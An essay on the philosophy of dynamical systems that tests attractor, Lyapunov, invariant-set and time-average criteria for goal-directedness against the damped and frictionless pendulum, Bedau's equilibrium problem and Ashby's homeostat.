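# Lyapunov functions and attractors as criteria for calling a dynamical process goal-directed

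## Attractors, Lyapunov functions and the cybernetic idea of a goal

In cybernetics and the philosophy of biology, a process is goal-directed if it tends towards some state and returns to it after a disturbance. A thermostat, for example, controls the temperature of a house in this way. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, took up such systems in the 1940s. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, dates philosophers' interest in goals to the same decade and attributes it partly to the rise of cybernetic systems in industry.

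Goals are hard to reconcile with physics because they lie in the future, while physical processes follow from past causes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* notes that the idea of a future state influencing the present seems unscientific to a Newtonian. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, argue that goals are consistent with physical determinism, and they trace much of the sciences' aversion to goals to ancient debates that treated mechanism and purpose as rivals. If they are right, we still have to determine when a process that obeys physical laws counts as pursuing a goal.

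Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change over time by a fixed rule, suggests a way to define a goal without any influence from the future. The goal can be the state or set of states where the process ends up, or the lowest value of some quantity that falls as the process runs. In both cases the rule depends only on the present state, and the destination is a property of the rule.

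### The terms, in one equation

The equation x' = −x can describe, for example, how a cup of coffee cools, where x is the number of degrees by which the coffee is warmer than the room. The larger the gap, the faster it closes. From a start x₀ the solution is x(t) = x₀e^(−t), so a gap of 8 degrees shrinks to 2.9 after one unit of time and to 1.1 after two.

The state space is the set of all conditions, or states, a system can be in. Here it is the number line, and each point is a state. A trajectory is the path the system follows through state space from a given start, which here leads towards 0 from the left or the right. The state 0 is a fixed point, which means that a system that starts there stays there. A set of states is invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. The interval from −1 to 1 is invariant, and so is the set of all positive numbers, because x approaches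 0 without ever reaching it.

An attractor is a closed invariant set that draws in every trajectory starting close enough to it ("closed" means that the set includes its own boundary). The single point 0 is an attractor, and its basin of attraction, the set of all starting states from which trajectories approach it, is the entire line. Other rules divide the line into separate basins. Under x' = x − x³, every positive start leads to 1 and every negative start to −1, while 0 is a fixed point but not an attractor, since any small push away from it grows. Principia Cybernetica Web compares attractors to lakes and basins to the land that drains into them.

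This definition is loose. Under x' = −x, the interval from −1 to 1 is also closed, invariant and attracting. The whole line qualifies trivially because no points lie outside it, and in the same way every process has its whole state space as an attractor. The term is useful only for an attractor smaller than its basin. When attractors are nested, it normally means the smallest.

A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, assigns to each state a number that never rises along a trajectory. It is strict if it falls everywhere outside the target set. For example, V = x²/2 is a Lyapunov function for x' = −x. By the chain rule, its rate of change is V' = x · x' = −x², which is negative everywhere except at 0, so V is strict with target set {0}. Mathematicians value such functions because they can use them to find where a system is heading without solving the equation.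 Lyapunov functions are not unique, since x⁴ also falls along the same trajectories. A constant never rises either, so every process has a Lyapunov function in the weak sense.

A potential is a function whose steepest descent the dynamics follow exactly. The function V = x²/2 is also a potential for x' = −x, because its slope is x and the state moves against that slope at exactly that rate. The function x⁴ is not a potential for this system, because steepest descent on it would give x' = −4x³, a different process that also converges to 0. Every potential is a Lyapunov function, but not every Lyapunov function is a potential, and a system with two variables can have a strict Lyapunov function and no potential. For example, the system x' = −x − y, y' = x − y spirals into the origin. The function (x² + y²)/2 falls at the rate x² + y² along the spiral, but the motion has a rotating part that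 steepest descent on a smooth function cannot produce.

### From a "final condition" to an attractor

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the founding text of the cybernetic account. It classifies behaviour from the outside, by how an object and its surroundings affect each other. Active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as aimed at a goal. A goal is a "final condition" in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or an event. In this sense a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose, but a roulette wheel does not, and neither does a clock, whose movement has no final condition.

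Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, and they use feedback to make their account somewhat more precise. A machine has negative feedback if the margin of error between its present state and the goal controls its behaviour, so that signals from the goal restrain movements that would overshoot. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. But they then describe purposeful behaviour that seems to lack it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for signals from the frog to correct. The two claims are consistent if the signal can come before the strike. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that is corrected by the error as it proceeds.

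By that standard, x' = −x is about the simplest feedback law. The target is 0, x is the error, and the correction is proportional to the error. But the same equation describes the cooling coffee, so we can't distinguish a controller from a cup of coffee by the equation alone. Requiring the object to supply its own energy partly guards against this confusion.

The 1943 paper also describes purposeful behavior that a criterion requiring convergence would exclude. A machine that chases a moving light with poorly damped feedback overshoots, corrects too hard, and swings wider and wider until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do much the same when they lift a glass of water to their mouths. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the patient's purpose as real but unfulfilled.

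Ernest Nagel, the philosopher of science, gave two behavioural marks of a goal that later writers have kept, plasticity and persistence. According to Bedau (1992), in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal if the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different initial positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to whatever threatens to prevent the goal. Bedau's example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. After a long drink the kidneys remove water faster, and after heavy sweating the muscles release more of it. The biologist E. S. Russell had formulated a rule close to plasticity, that the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it, which appears with his other rules in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*.

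Nagel saw that the two marks alone would make "well nigh all processes", as Bedau quotes him, goal-directed, including marbles in bowls and pendulums, so the label would distinguish nothing. He therefore added that the variables governing the behaviour must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. His example is the Watt governor, the pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. When the governor is detached, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The machine's construction, rather than a law of nature, makes them depend on each other. Bedau fairly complains that Nagel never makes clear which variables have to be independent.

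In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2023), the Belgian cybernetician Francis Heylighen interprets a goal mathematically, as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. He argues that this explains the behavioural features earlier writers had listed: equifinality (reaching the same end from different starts), plasticity, persistence, negative feedback, and concerted action (many parts contributing to one result).

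Suppose a disturbance moves the state from x to x + d. If the future depends only on the present state, the disturbed system behaves exactly like one that started at x + d. Under x' = −x, for example, its trajectory (x + d)e^(−t) still goes to 0. Returning after a disturbance and arriving from a different start are therefore the same property, a wide basin of attraction. The return is guaranteed only if the disturbance leaves the state inside the basin and does not change the rule by which the state changes. Carrying the coffee into a hotter room does change that rule, and so moves the attractor.

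"Far from equilibrium" describes a state that lasts only while energy or matter flows through the system, as in a flame or a living cell. Coffee at room temperature is at equilibrium, so Heylighen's account excludes it. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, quote his reason for the restriction, that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show what people would intuitively call goal-directedness. They object that the restriction also excludes systems that have no evident energy variable, however rich their behaviour, such as the simulated patterns they study. The restriction comes from thermodynamics and adds nothing to the mathematics of attractors. A flame recovering from a draught and a cooling cup of coffee can follow the same equation near their steady states.

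Other writers in this tradition modify the idea that goals are attractors. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe transient attractors, which appear and disappear as an organism acts. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* allows that equifinality need not mean an end-state of the dynamics. It instead requires that the system at least appear to choose its direction, unlike a leaf in the wind. *A Matter of Time* (2026) accepts that a system may compensate for disturbances and return to an attractor, but denies that this amounts to anticipation by the system itself.

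The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield states the idea as explicit conditions in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2012). In his model, time runs in steps and each state groups many microscopic states together. At each step, a function assigns every individual a goal based on its own history and that of its environment. Butterfield requires that an individual stay in its goal state forever once it enters it, and that the function keep assigning that goal once the individual has attained it. He writes that these points together encode "the idea that a goal-state is an attractor".

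That seems to me too strong for the conditions as they stand, because they only make the goal an invariant set. The attraction comes from another part of the model, where an individual that has not reached its goal jumps to a random state at each step and so, given enough randomness, reaches the goal in the long run. Butterfield acknowledges that this does not deserve to be called "control" or "feedback", and that rules that reduce the difference from the goal could replace the random search.

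Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from computer science. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a broad basin, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The essay's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly stepping down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites its current estimate during a run, the program still arrives at 1.414.

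The essay's claim that the starting estimate can be any number is an overstatement. The program arrives at minus the square root of two if it starts from −1, and it stops at once if it starts from 0, because the slope there is zero. If it starts from 30, with the step size in the essay, each step overshoots further than the last. The basin therefore has edges, as the essay says elsewhere of all basins.

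Flint considers the whole system, builders and house together, and does not look for a separate agent inside it. A system optimizes more strongly the more kinds of disturbance it can absorb and the larger they can be. A ball in a valley optimizes weakly, and a robot that carries the ball to the bottom over obstacles optimizes more strongly. The robot is also retargetable, since a tiny change to its memory gives it a new destination. Flint does not offer this as a definition of goal-directedness. The essay counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent, so its definition of an optimizing system applies to goals only if one drops that distinction.

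### How small must the target be?

Flint's definition is close to the textbook notion of an attractor, except that it requires a "small" target set and a "broad" basin. This size condition excludes a capped bottle, which keeps its water in but has a target set (water inside the bottle) that is the same as its basin, so the system has nothing to move towards. The universe as a whole drifts towards maximum entropy, but nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to that, and Flint rates it an extremely weak optimizing system at best.

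Commenters on the essay objected that it has no rule for how much smaller than the basin the target must be. A target set with one state fewer than the basin would technically satisfy the definition. The ratio of basin to target is also easy to inflate, because adding a thousand dummy variables that the dynamics reset to zero at every step makes any system's basin enormous while its target stays the same size.

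*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that counting points is a poor way to define "smaller" in an infinite space, because the interval from −1 to 1 contains as many points as the whole number line. The paper compares probabilities instead. A process that ends in the target is unremarkable if the target was already the more likely place to be.

Probability solves the counting problem but requires a distribution over starting states, which the rule x' = −x does not include. An observer has to supply one, and two observers with different distributions can disagree about whether the same process is optimizing. Measuring by length does not help, because stretching part of the line changes lengths without changing which states lead to which.

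*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) would accept that result, since it argues that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure. Bedau rejects a cruder, related view that a system has a goal only if people are interested in its end state. He replies that there are surely undiscovered organisms, and that they have goals that interest nobody.

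Agreeing on a measure of size would still leave some unease. *Defining optimization* lists "attractors as boring optimization" among its difficult cases, since most definitions count any trajectory that starts in a basin as optimizing, while people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. It also notes that one can always say a process was optimizing for its exact outcome. I think the size dispute matters less than its prominence suggests. It is serious for bottle caps and universes, but for systems that circle or wander, the first question is whether they converge on anything at all.

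### Four criteria

The accounts above share a core and differ mostly in what they add to it: a supply of energy, independent variables, or a limit on size. The four versions below leave out these additions to test the core by itself. Their names are not standard terms and apply only here.

- The attractor criterion: a process is goal-directed if and only if it converges to an attractor, which is its goal.
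- The Lyapunov criterion: a process is goal-directed if and only if it has a Lyapunov function, whose low values are its goal.
- The invariant-set criterion: a process is goal-directed if it stays within an invariant set, which is its goal (the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby built a machine around a similar idea).
- The time-average criterion: a process is goal-directed if some quantity has the right time average, that is, the right mean along the trajectory over a long stretch of time.

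A constant function would satisfy the Lyapunov criterion for any process, so the criterion must also require the function to be strict for some target set smaller than the state space. It then agrees with the attractor criterion in the most familiar setting, a fixed point that nearby trajectories stay near and converge to. José Luis Massera proved in 1949 that a strict Lyapunov function exists around any such point.

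Elsewhere the two criteria can disagree. Under x' = 1, the state moves right at constant speed forever, so the function −x always decreases, but there is no attractor. Flint gives a similar example of a person working to make money. The bank balance has no upper bound and the target is a direction with no end point, but most people would say that this person has a goal.

The last two criteria are weaker. A point that circles the origin at a constant distance satisfies both, because it never leaves its circle and its average position over many turns is the origin. But it converges to no attractor and has no strict Lyapunov function. The cooling coffee satisfies all four criteria, so that example cannot help in choosing between them.

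Harder cases can test the criterion if there is a way to judge which processes have goals without relying on it. Ordinary usage and the practice of biologists and engineers provide an imperfect basis for such judgements. We can then ask of each case, from a marble in a bowl to learning algorithms that never settle, whether the criterion admits something that has no goal or excludes something that has one.

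## The marble in a bowl and the pendulum

A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth in smaller and smaller swings until it rests at the bottom. A pendulum that loses energy to friction does much the same. Both return after a push and end in the same place from many starting points, so they show persistence and plasticity, Nagel's two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Yet few people would say that either has a goal. If the attractor and Lyapunov criteria count them as goal-directed, anyone who uses those criteria needs to either add a further condition or defend this surprising result.

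### Why the damped pendulum comes to rest

*Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (2023), a review for neuroscientists, introduces attractors with a ball rolling in a valley. The state of such a ball, or of a marble in a bowl, consists of its position and speed. A pendulum's state likewise consists of the angle θ between its rod and the vertical and the speed v at which that angle changes. In suitable units, the pendulum obeys θ' = v and v' = −sin θ − δv, where −sin θ is the pull of gravity towards the bottom and δ is the strength of the friction.

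The energy is E = v²/2 + (1 − cos θ), a term for motion plus a term for height. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate E' = v · v' + sin θ · θ' = −δv². E' is never positive, so the energy is a Lyapunov function. But E' is zero whenever v is zero, which happens at the end of every swing, when the bob stops for an instant, so the energy is not a strict Lyapunov function for the target set that contains only the state of rest. The formula for E' alone does not rule out a pendulum that stops halfway up and stays there.

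LaSalle's invariance principle closes the gap. If a trajectory stays in a bounded region where a Lyapunov function never rises, it approaches the largest invariant set among the states where the function is not falling. Ohio State University's *LaSalle's Invariance Principle* (2025) defines that set in two steps. For the pendulum, the first step selects the states where the energy is not falling, which are those with v = 0. The second keeps only the states from which the pendulum would stay at v = 0. A bob that has stopped at angle θ accelerates at −sin θ, so it starts moving again unless sin θ = 0. That leaves two states, hanging straight down and balancing upright. The upright state has energy 2. A pendulum that starts with less energy can never gain the difference, so it must approach the hanging state.

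With more energy, the pendulum may go over the top a few times before friction leaves it with too little energy to do so again. Nearly all of these starting states also end with the bob hanging. In the exceptions, the pendulum loses exactly enough energy to come to a halt upright. These starting states form thin curves in the state space.

For small swings, where sin θ is close to θ, the pendulum also has a strict Lyapunov function, W = (θ² + v² + δθv)/2, with δ less than 2. Its rate of change is W' = −δW, so W falls at the turning points too. If δ is 0.2, W loses about 72% of its value in each full swing. The damped pendulum therefore meets both criteria, with rest as its goal.

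### The equilibrium problem

Bedau calls systems that tend towards a steady state "equilibrium systems". They include the mechanism that regulates the water in a mammal's blood, which has a goal, so an account of goals cannot simply exclude all equilibrium systems. The equilibrium problem is to find a condition that excludes the marble and the pendulum but includes this mechanism. Bedau tries six conditions on behalf of Nagel and others.

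Nagel asked for independent variables, which on the plainest reading means that at least two must govern the system. An ideal pendulum fails this condition because it responds to gravity alone. Bedau then describes one pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature, and another hung from a balloon, where gravity varies slightly as the balloon rises and sinks (by about 0.03% per kilometre). Each has two independent variables, but the added variable does not give it a goal. Most real pendulums also meet the condition, since they are affected by other factors such as air resistance, so it excludes little beyond idealised textbook cases.

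Temperature does nothing to bring the bob back, so one might count only restoring forces and require two of them. For the concentration of water in the blood, the kidneys and the muscles would qualify. But so would gravity and a magnet under a steel bob, and a magnetic pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the blood. The kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the concentration of water, and they are no more coordinated with each other than gravity is with magnetism.

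Nagel may instead have meant that the forces deflecting a system must be independent of those restoring it. The two balance automatically in a pendulum, but they also balance in every working goal-directed system, because a system is persistent when its restoring forces match whatever deflects it. The independence condition would therefore exclude nearly everything that has a goal.

Nagel replied that the forces need only be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. His example is again the Watt governor, which loses this balance when someone detaches it. Bedau answered that if the bowl is shattered, no force brings back a marble that someone pushes aside, so the intact bowl also owes its balance partly to its structure. The marble therefore meets the amended condition for the same reason as the governor.

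The last condition, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between deflection and restoration must not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a rubber band, a steel bob and an electromagnet. It hangs from the bob of a second pendulum in a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the chamber's temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections are very indirect, but the device still seems to have no goal.

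Each of these counterexamples is convincing, but together they are weaker as a proof that no condition on the dynamics could ever work, because the failure of six conditions does not show that a seventh would fail. The argument also moves from "this addition does not create a goal" to "no series of additions does", which is the same step that produces the paradox of the heap. Bedau's additions are haphazard, but a long series of well-chosen ones, such as a sensor, a motor and a link between them, could turn a pendulum into a guided missile, which Bedau counts as goal-directed.

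### Value for a beneficiary

Bedau's own explanation is that equilibrium systems lack goals when their behaviour is of no value for anything. He supports this with two cases in which the marble has a use. In the first, a creature keeps its balance with an organ in which a marble-like object rests at the bottom of a bowl-like one. In the second, people place a bowl with a marble on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. The marble moves exactly as it did before, but the organ and the instrument have functions and are at least parts of goal-directed systems. Bedau concludes that they differ from the ordinary marble in a bowl because their behaviour is beneficial.

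If that is right, no criterion that refers only to the marble's state space and the rule it follows can be sufficient, because both are the same in the kitchen and in the organ. That includes the attractor and Lyapunov criteria.

Bedau argues that becoming part of a more complex system is not what makes the difference for the marble, because a complex solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without any goal appearing. This shows that complex surroundings are not enough, but not that the rest must be value, because the creature also differs from a solar system in its organisation. Signals from the organ presumably steer the creature's muscles, which then restore its balance, and the solar system has no such feedback loop.

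Bedau presents value as necessary but not sufficient for a goal. That is prudent, because a gambler who has bet on the marble settling benefits when it does, and the bet gives the marble no goal. He also allows that the value need not be real, as long as an appropriate person believed in it or intended it. An accidental weapon is a harder case for his view. Tugby cites a 1950 remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that a weapon could, contrary to its designer's intentions, be organised so that it kills innocent victims. If such a weapon followed its victims around obstacles, and nobody gained from this or ever thought anyone would, it would still seem natural to say that the weapon was after them.

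Bedau would probably say that the weapon is malfunctioning. He objects that, on the purely behavioural account, a defective device would be "directed to the wrong goal". Many people would agree that a thermostat whose faulty sensor keeps a house at 30 degrees still has 20 as its goal. The weapon and the thermostat support opposite conclusions because "goal" can mean what a thing is for or what it is going after. Value explains the first sense well, but the attractor criterion was an attempt to capture the second.

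A vortex in a draining bath lasts only while water flows in, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests of its own. He thinks people, animals and plants do have interests, but admits that only a theory of value could explain why. Barandiaran and Rama offer a possible explanation. In an organism, each part relies on the others to keep the whole going, so a heart that pumps too slowly fails by a standard that the organism sets. A marble's bowl does not depend on the marble, and the marble sets no such standard.

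### Energy and work

Heylighen excludes the marble by requiring the attractor to be far from thermodynamic equilibrium. One can defend this requirement on independent grounds. A marble at the bottom of a bowl would stay there forever in a sealed box, but a living cell has to keep taking in energy to stay alive, so it has something to achieve even when nothing disturbs it.

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, raises a similar difficulty. In *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, beim Graben (2014) notes that from this stance a damped oscillator desires to come to rest, and he too then requires an open system with an outside source of energy. His main example is tiny nickel spheres floating on water in an alternating magnetic field, where they line up into snake-like chains. When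 a chain picks up a plastic bead as a head, it swims, collects loose spheres and speeds up as it grows. Journalists and physicists described it as hungry and bad-tempered, though ordinary mechanics and electromagnetism fully explain its motion.

The chains meet the energy condition, but it is doubtful that they have goals. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from Heylighen's own research group, CLEA, adds a further requirement: a goal-directed system must need to act to maintain itself, and must succeed both with and without disturbances. Convection cells, the rolling currents in a liquid heated from below, are far from equilibrium and organise themselves, but the paper excludes them because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them.

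Bedau's most elaborate pendulum raises a further problem for the energy condition. In a gravity-free chamber, an electromagnet replaces gravity, and the bob keeps its resting place only while the current flows. If the coil is part of the system, the system has an attractor that depends on a steady supply of energy, and strengthening the magnet makes that attractor as robust as one likes. Yet it is still a pendulum, so the condition rules out the ordinary marble but not powered systems like this one. Cool and colleagues also object that the condition excludes simulated patterns.

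Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, also believe that dissipation, or continually using up an energy supply, is not enough to make a process goal-directed. They distinguish "terminal" processes from "target-directed" ones. A terminal process runs until some variable reaches a maximum or minimum fixed by outside conditions, as when a thrown object falls to the ground or two magnets pull together. The marble's motion is clearly a terminal process. A target-directed process does work to change what would otherwise happen, and that work benefits some recipient.

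A whirlpool or a convection cell is still terminal in this sense. It uses up the temperature or pressure difference that drives it. Its shape follows from that difference and the material, so no individual produces the shape, and no part of it stores the shape in a form it could copy.

The simplest target-directed system they describe is the hypothetical "autogen". Two catalysts each speed up the formation of the other, and the reaction also yields molecules that assemble into a closed shell, like that of a virus. Without the shell, the catalysts would use up their ingredients and drift apart, and the shell would stop growing without the reaction to replenish its molecules. When the two processes are combined, the reaction keeps supplying shell molecules, and the finished shell traps the catalysts and stops the reaction before the ingredients are gone. If the shell breaks where ingredients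 are available, the reaction starts again and continues until a shell has closed.

Unlike the marble, which returns because of a bowl it did not make, the autogen rebuilds the structure that brings it back. But its target, the closed shell, is inert. No energy has to flow through the shell, so it is not the kind of state that Heylighen's condition requires. Deacon and García-Valdecasas also point out that a person who stirs tea to dissolve the sugar is working towards an equilibrium. If a goal can be an equilibrium, the energy condition should apply to the system that pursues the goal and not to the goal itself.

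Their claim that no work pulls things towards a terminal state is wrong in the ordinary mechanical sense, since gravity does work on a falling marble. The claim makes sense only for work drawn from an energy store that the system itself controls. The criterion then depends largely on who or what benefits. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, requires an individual, a capacity to act on its own behalf, and a beneficiary of the action, and he cites Bedau on the good. This repair is therefore close to Bedau's value account, although it starts from thermodynamics.

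### Causal structure and dispositions

Another approach is to consider only how the convergence comes about. A chicken pecks at a grain wherever the grain lies. A feathered mechanical toy that pecks at one fixed spot might look just as purposeful if a grain happened to be there, but it would miss if the grain were moved. On this view, the chicken is goal-directed because differences in the grain's position cause matching differences in the peck. The chicken does not need a mental picture of the outcome.

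Matching alone would count the marble as goal-directed, since its motion also varies with its displacement, so the view needs a rule that a response must not follow inevitably from its stimulus. We must be able to imagine an alternative response, such as a chicken always pecking to the left of the grain. A pendulum seems to allow no alternative, because gravity determines what it does at each angle. But to imagine the odd chicken we have to change its nervous system, and it is hard to see why we may change a nervous system but not a bowl. If we moved the bowl's hollow to the left, the marble would always settle to the left. Nagel faced the same difficulty with the shattered bowl.

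Tugby starts from systems that never reach their goals. A cat that crouches at a mousehole is trying to catch a mouse even if no mouse comes out. Having this goal doesn't require that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared. Suppose its owner would offer it salmon at that moment. The cat would then abandon the mouse, although it had been trying to catch one until then. Philosophers call this kind of interference a "fink". In the opposite kind of case, a bird of prey that always wounds its victims without killing them behaves as if wounding were its goal.

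Finks matter for the attractor criterion because a basin of attraction is a collection of such conditionals, one for each possible starting state. Suppose a device will pull an ordinary bowl away as soon as anyone touches the marble in it. The marble would not return after a push, even though the bowl has not yet changed. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real power of certain complex systems, like the fragility of a glass, and that this power explains the conditionals. A system can have a goal it never reaches, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

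This deals with failure, but it does not exclude the marble, whose power to settle at the bottom of the bowl is both plastic and persistent. Tugby says questions remain about how plastic and persistent a power must be, and that if the threshold is low, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed.

### A scale with the marble near the bottom

One can accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree, rather than look for a threshold. Cool and colleagues favour a single spectrum that includes the ball in the bowl. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a workshop paper, also treats goals as a matter of degree, but its scale begins with far-from-equilibrium systems that use information about their surroundings to keep themselves viable, so the marble would score zero.

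Nagel's worry that the label would distinguish nothing is a good objection to a yes-or-no label but a poor one to a scale. Every object has a temperature, and thermometers are useful because the temperatures differ. Flint ranks optimizing systems by the disturbances they can absorb. A marble can absorb one sort, a displacement that leaves it inside the rim. A woodpecker hunting for grubs can cope with wind, a missing branch or an empty tree, so it would rank far above the marble.

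Bedau would object that the difference is one of kind, because adding a magnet to a pendulum does not bring it slightly closer to having a goal. A supporter of the scale can answer that the magnet adds force but doesn't let the pendulum handle any new kind of disturbance. Defining the scale is harder, because it requires counting kinds of disturbance, and the count depends on how one describes them, much as the size of a basin depends on the measure. Still, the scale is the only one of these options that keeps most of the attractor criterion. It drops the claim that having an attractor determines whether a process has a goal, but it still measures the attractor's robustness.

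### The frictionless pendulum

If we set the friction δ to zero, the energy's rate of change is zero everywhere, so energy is conserved. It is still a Lyapunov function in the weak sense, and lecture notes from the University of British Columbia count it as one. The hanging position is therefore stable but not asymptotically stable (notes from KTH in Stockholm, 2010), which means that a pendulum that starts near it stays near it without converging to it.

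The frictionless pendulum does not converge to anything else either. Each ordinary swing repeats exactly, so a pendulum that starts outside a given set keeps returning to its starting state and never settles towards the set. The only attractor is therefore the trivial one, the whole state space. The repetition also rules out a strict Lyapunov function, because a quantity that fell throughout a swing could not return to its starting value when the swing repeated. The frictionless pendulum is therefore not goal-directed by either criterion.

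By these criteria, a pendulum in a vacuum has no goal but acquires one when air enters the chamber. Most people would welcome the first result, but it makes the second harder to accept. Friction matters because it removes information about the initial state from the pendulum. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that if many initial states lead to one goal, the information about the initial state must pass to something outside the agent. In the damped pendulum, it passes to the air and the pivot as heat. The area of a patch of possible states shrinks by the factor e^(−δt), whereas without friction it stays constant. If we count every molecule of the air and the pivot as part of an isolated system, the shrinking disappears and so does the attractor. Samengo concludes that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour can depend on what we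 define as the agent.

Bedau nevertheless lists the frictionless pendulum among his equilibrium systems, with regular swinging as its equilibrium state, and he holds that all such systems are persistent. But if a pendulum is swinging 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to each side and someone doubles its speed with a push at the bottom, it will swing about 0.2 radians to each side forever, so it is not persistent with respect to its original swing.

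One could take the pendulum's goal to be swinging, whatever the size of the swing. Most pushes would leave that goal intact, but only because nearly every state already meets it, and the pendulum would have nothing to restore. Or one could take the goal to be the bottom of the arc. Bedau describes persistence in terms of deflecting forces that restoring forces eventually balance, and gravity does eventually stop the bob and send it back. He also says that the approach he is criticising requires goal-directed systems only to "oscillate around their goals or approach them asymptotically". The pendulum qualifies under that wording, and its average position is the bottom of the arc, however widely it swings.

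The wording seems too permissive, as repeated pushes show. Suppose both pendulums start at rest and receive one push per full swing, each changing the velocity by 0.1 in a random direction. With δ = 0.2, the damped pendulum typically swings about 0.12 radians after a push, no matter how long the pushes continue. Under the small-swing equations, the frictionless pendulum typically reaches about 1 radian after a hundred pushes, and its swings tend to keep growing as the pushes continue.

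A room's temperature under a thermostat also oscillates around its target as the heating switches on and off, but it returns to the same narrow band after someone opens and closes a window. The thermostat's settings largely determine the width of that band. The width of the frictionless pendulum's swing depends entirely on how it started and which pushes it has received, so this pendulum lacks the persistence that made the damped pendulum a counterexample.

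## Ashby's homeostat: a goal as a region to stay in

A thermostat keeps a room within a narrow band of temperatures rather than at a single temperature, so the band is a more natural candidate for its goal than a point. Ashby based a theory of adaptation on regions of this kind. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain how a nervous system that works like a machine can learn behaviour that benefits the animal. For example, a kitten may walk almost into the first fire it meets, but with experience it learns to sit at a comfortable distance. Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to test his explanation.

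### Four magnets and their switches

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The machine's four main variables are the angles by which the magnets deviate from their central positions. Each unit sends a current roughly proportional to its magnet's deviation to coils in the other three units. The current turns their magnets, which changes the currents those units send back. These connections form twenty interlaced feedback loops.

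Each current passes through one component that sets its direction and another that sets its strength before it reaches a coil. Under some settings, the magnets move to the centre and return there after a push. Under others, a small deviation grows as its effects travel round the loops, and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster, which Ashby calls a runaway.

With fixed settings, the homeostat would be an ordinary feedback device that works only if someone has wired it correctly. But each unit also has a rotary switch with 25 positions, which give an incoming current different directions and strengths. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet deviates by about 45°, a relay closes and the unit's switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet returns within the limit. The search is blind,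 because the failure of one setting provides no information about which to try next. But the order of the settings is fixed in advance, so the machine as a whole is still deterministic.

Ashby tested the homeostat by reversing its connections. In the simplest trial, a single unit fed its output back into itself, and its magnet returned to the centre when the operator pushed it aside. The operator then reversed the connection, so that the feedback increased every deviation. The magnet moved past the limit, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to be stable. After a second reversal, the first three settings were unstable and the fourth was stable.

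In a trial with two units, the operator reversed the effect of the first magnet on the second. The switch then reversed the effect of the second on the first, which made the pair stable again. Ashby also joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre that forced them to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The fibre made a group of three units unstable until the switches reached a setting that restored stability. When the operator removed the fibre, the group became unstable again, because the new setting was stable only with the fibre in place.

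Ashby called such a system "ultrastable". An ordinary stable system corrects deviations under one fixed arrangement, while an ultrastable system also replaces its arrangement when that arrangement fails. He compared it with an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the ailerons (the hinged flaps that roll the aeroplane) the wrong way round, it keeps making each roll worse. An ultrastable one would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing deviation would cause it to try new connections until one levelled the aeroplane, if there was enough time.

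The trials were small. A simple feedback loop connected at random has about an even chance of being stable, so it is unsurprising that one unit found a working setting within four attempts. Ashby notes that stability usually requires more careful coordination as the number of variables grows, so a blind search of a large system could take a very long time.

### Essential variables

For an animal, the counterpart of the 45° limit is the range of conditions in which it can live. Ashby calls a variable essential if it is closely related to survival and if a marked change in it sooner or later brings marked changes in the other essential variables. A man's systolic blood pressure is essential, because a fall from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury will soon kill him. The length of his hair is not, because cutting it from four inches to one has only trivial effects. The concentration of glucose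 in his blood should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. Ashby defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within such limits. A cat's behaviour near a fire is adaptive because it keeps the temperature of the cat's skin within limits. Ashby also applies the definition to houses and to the springs and brakes of cars.

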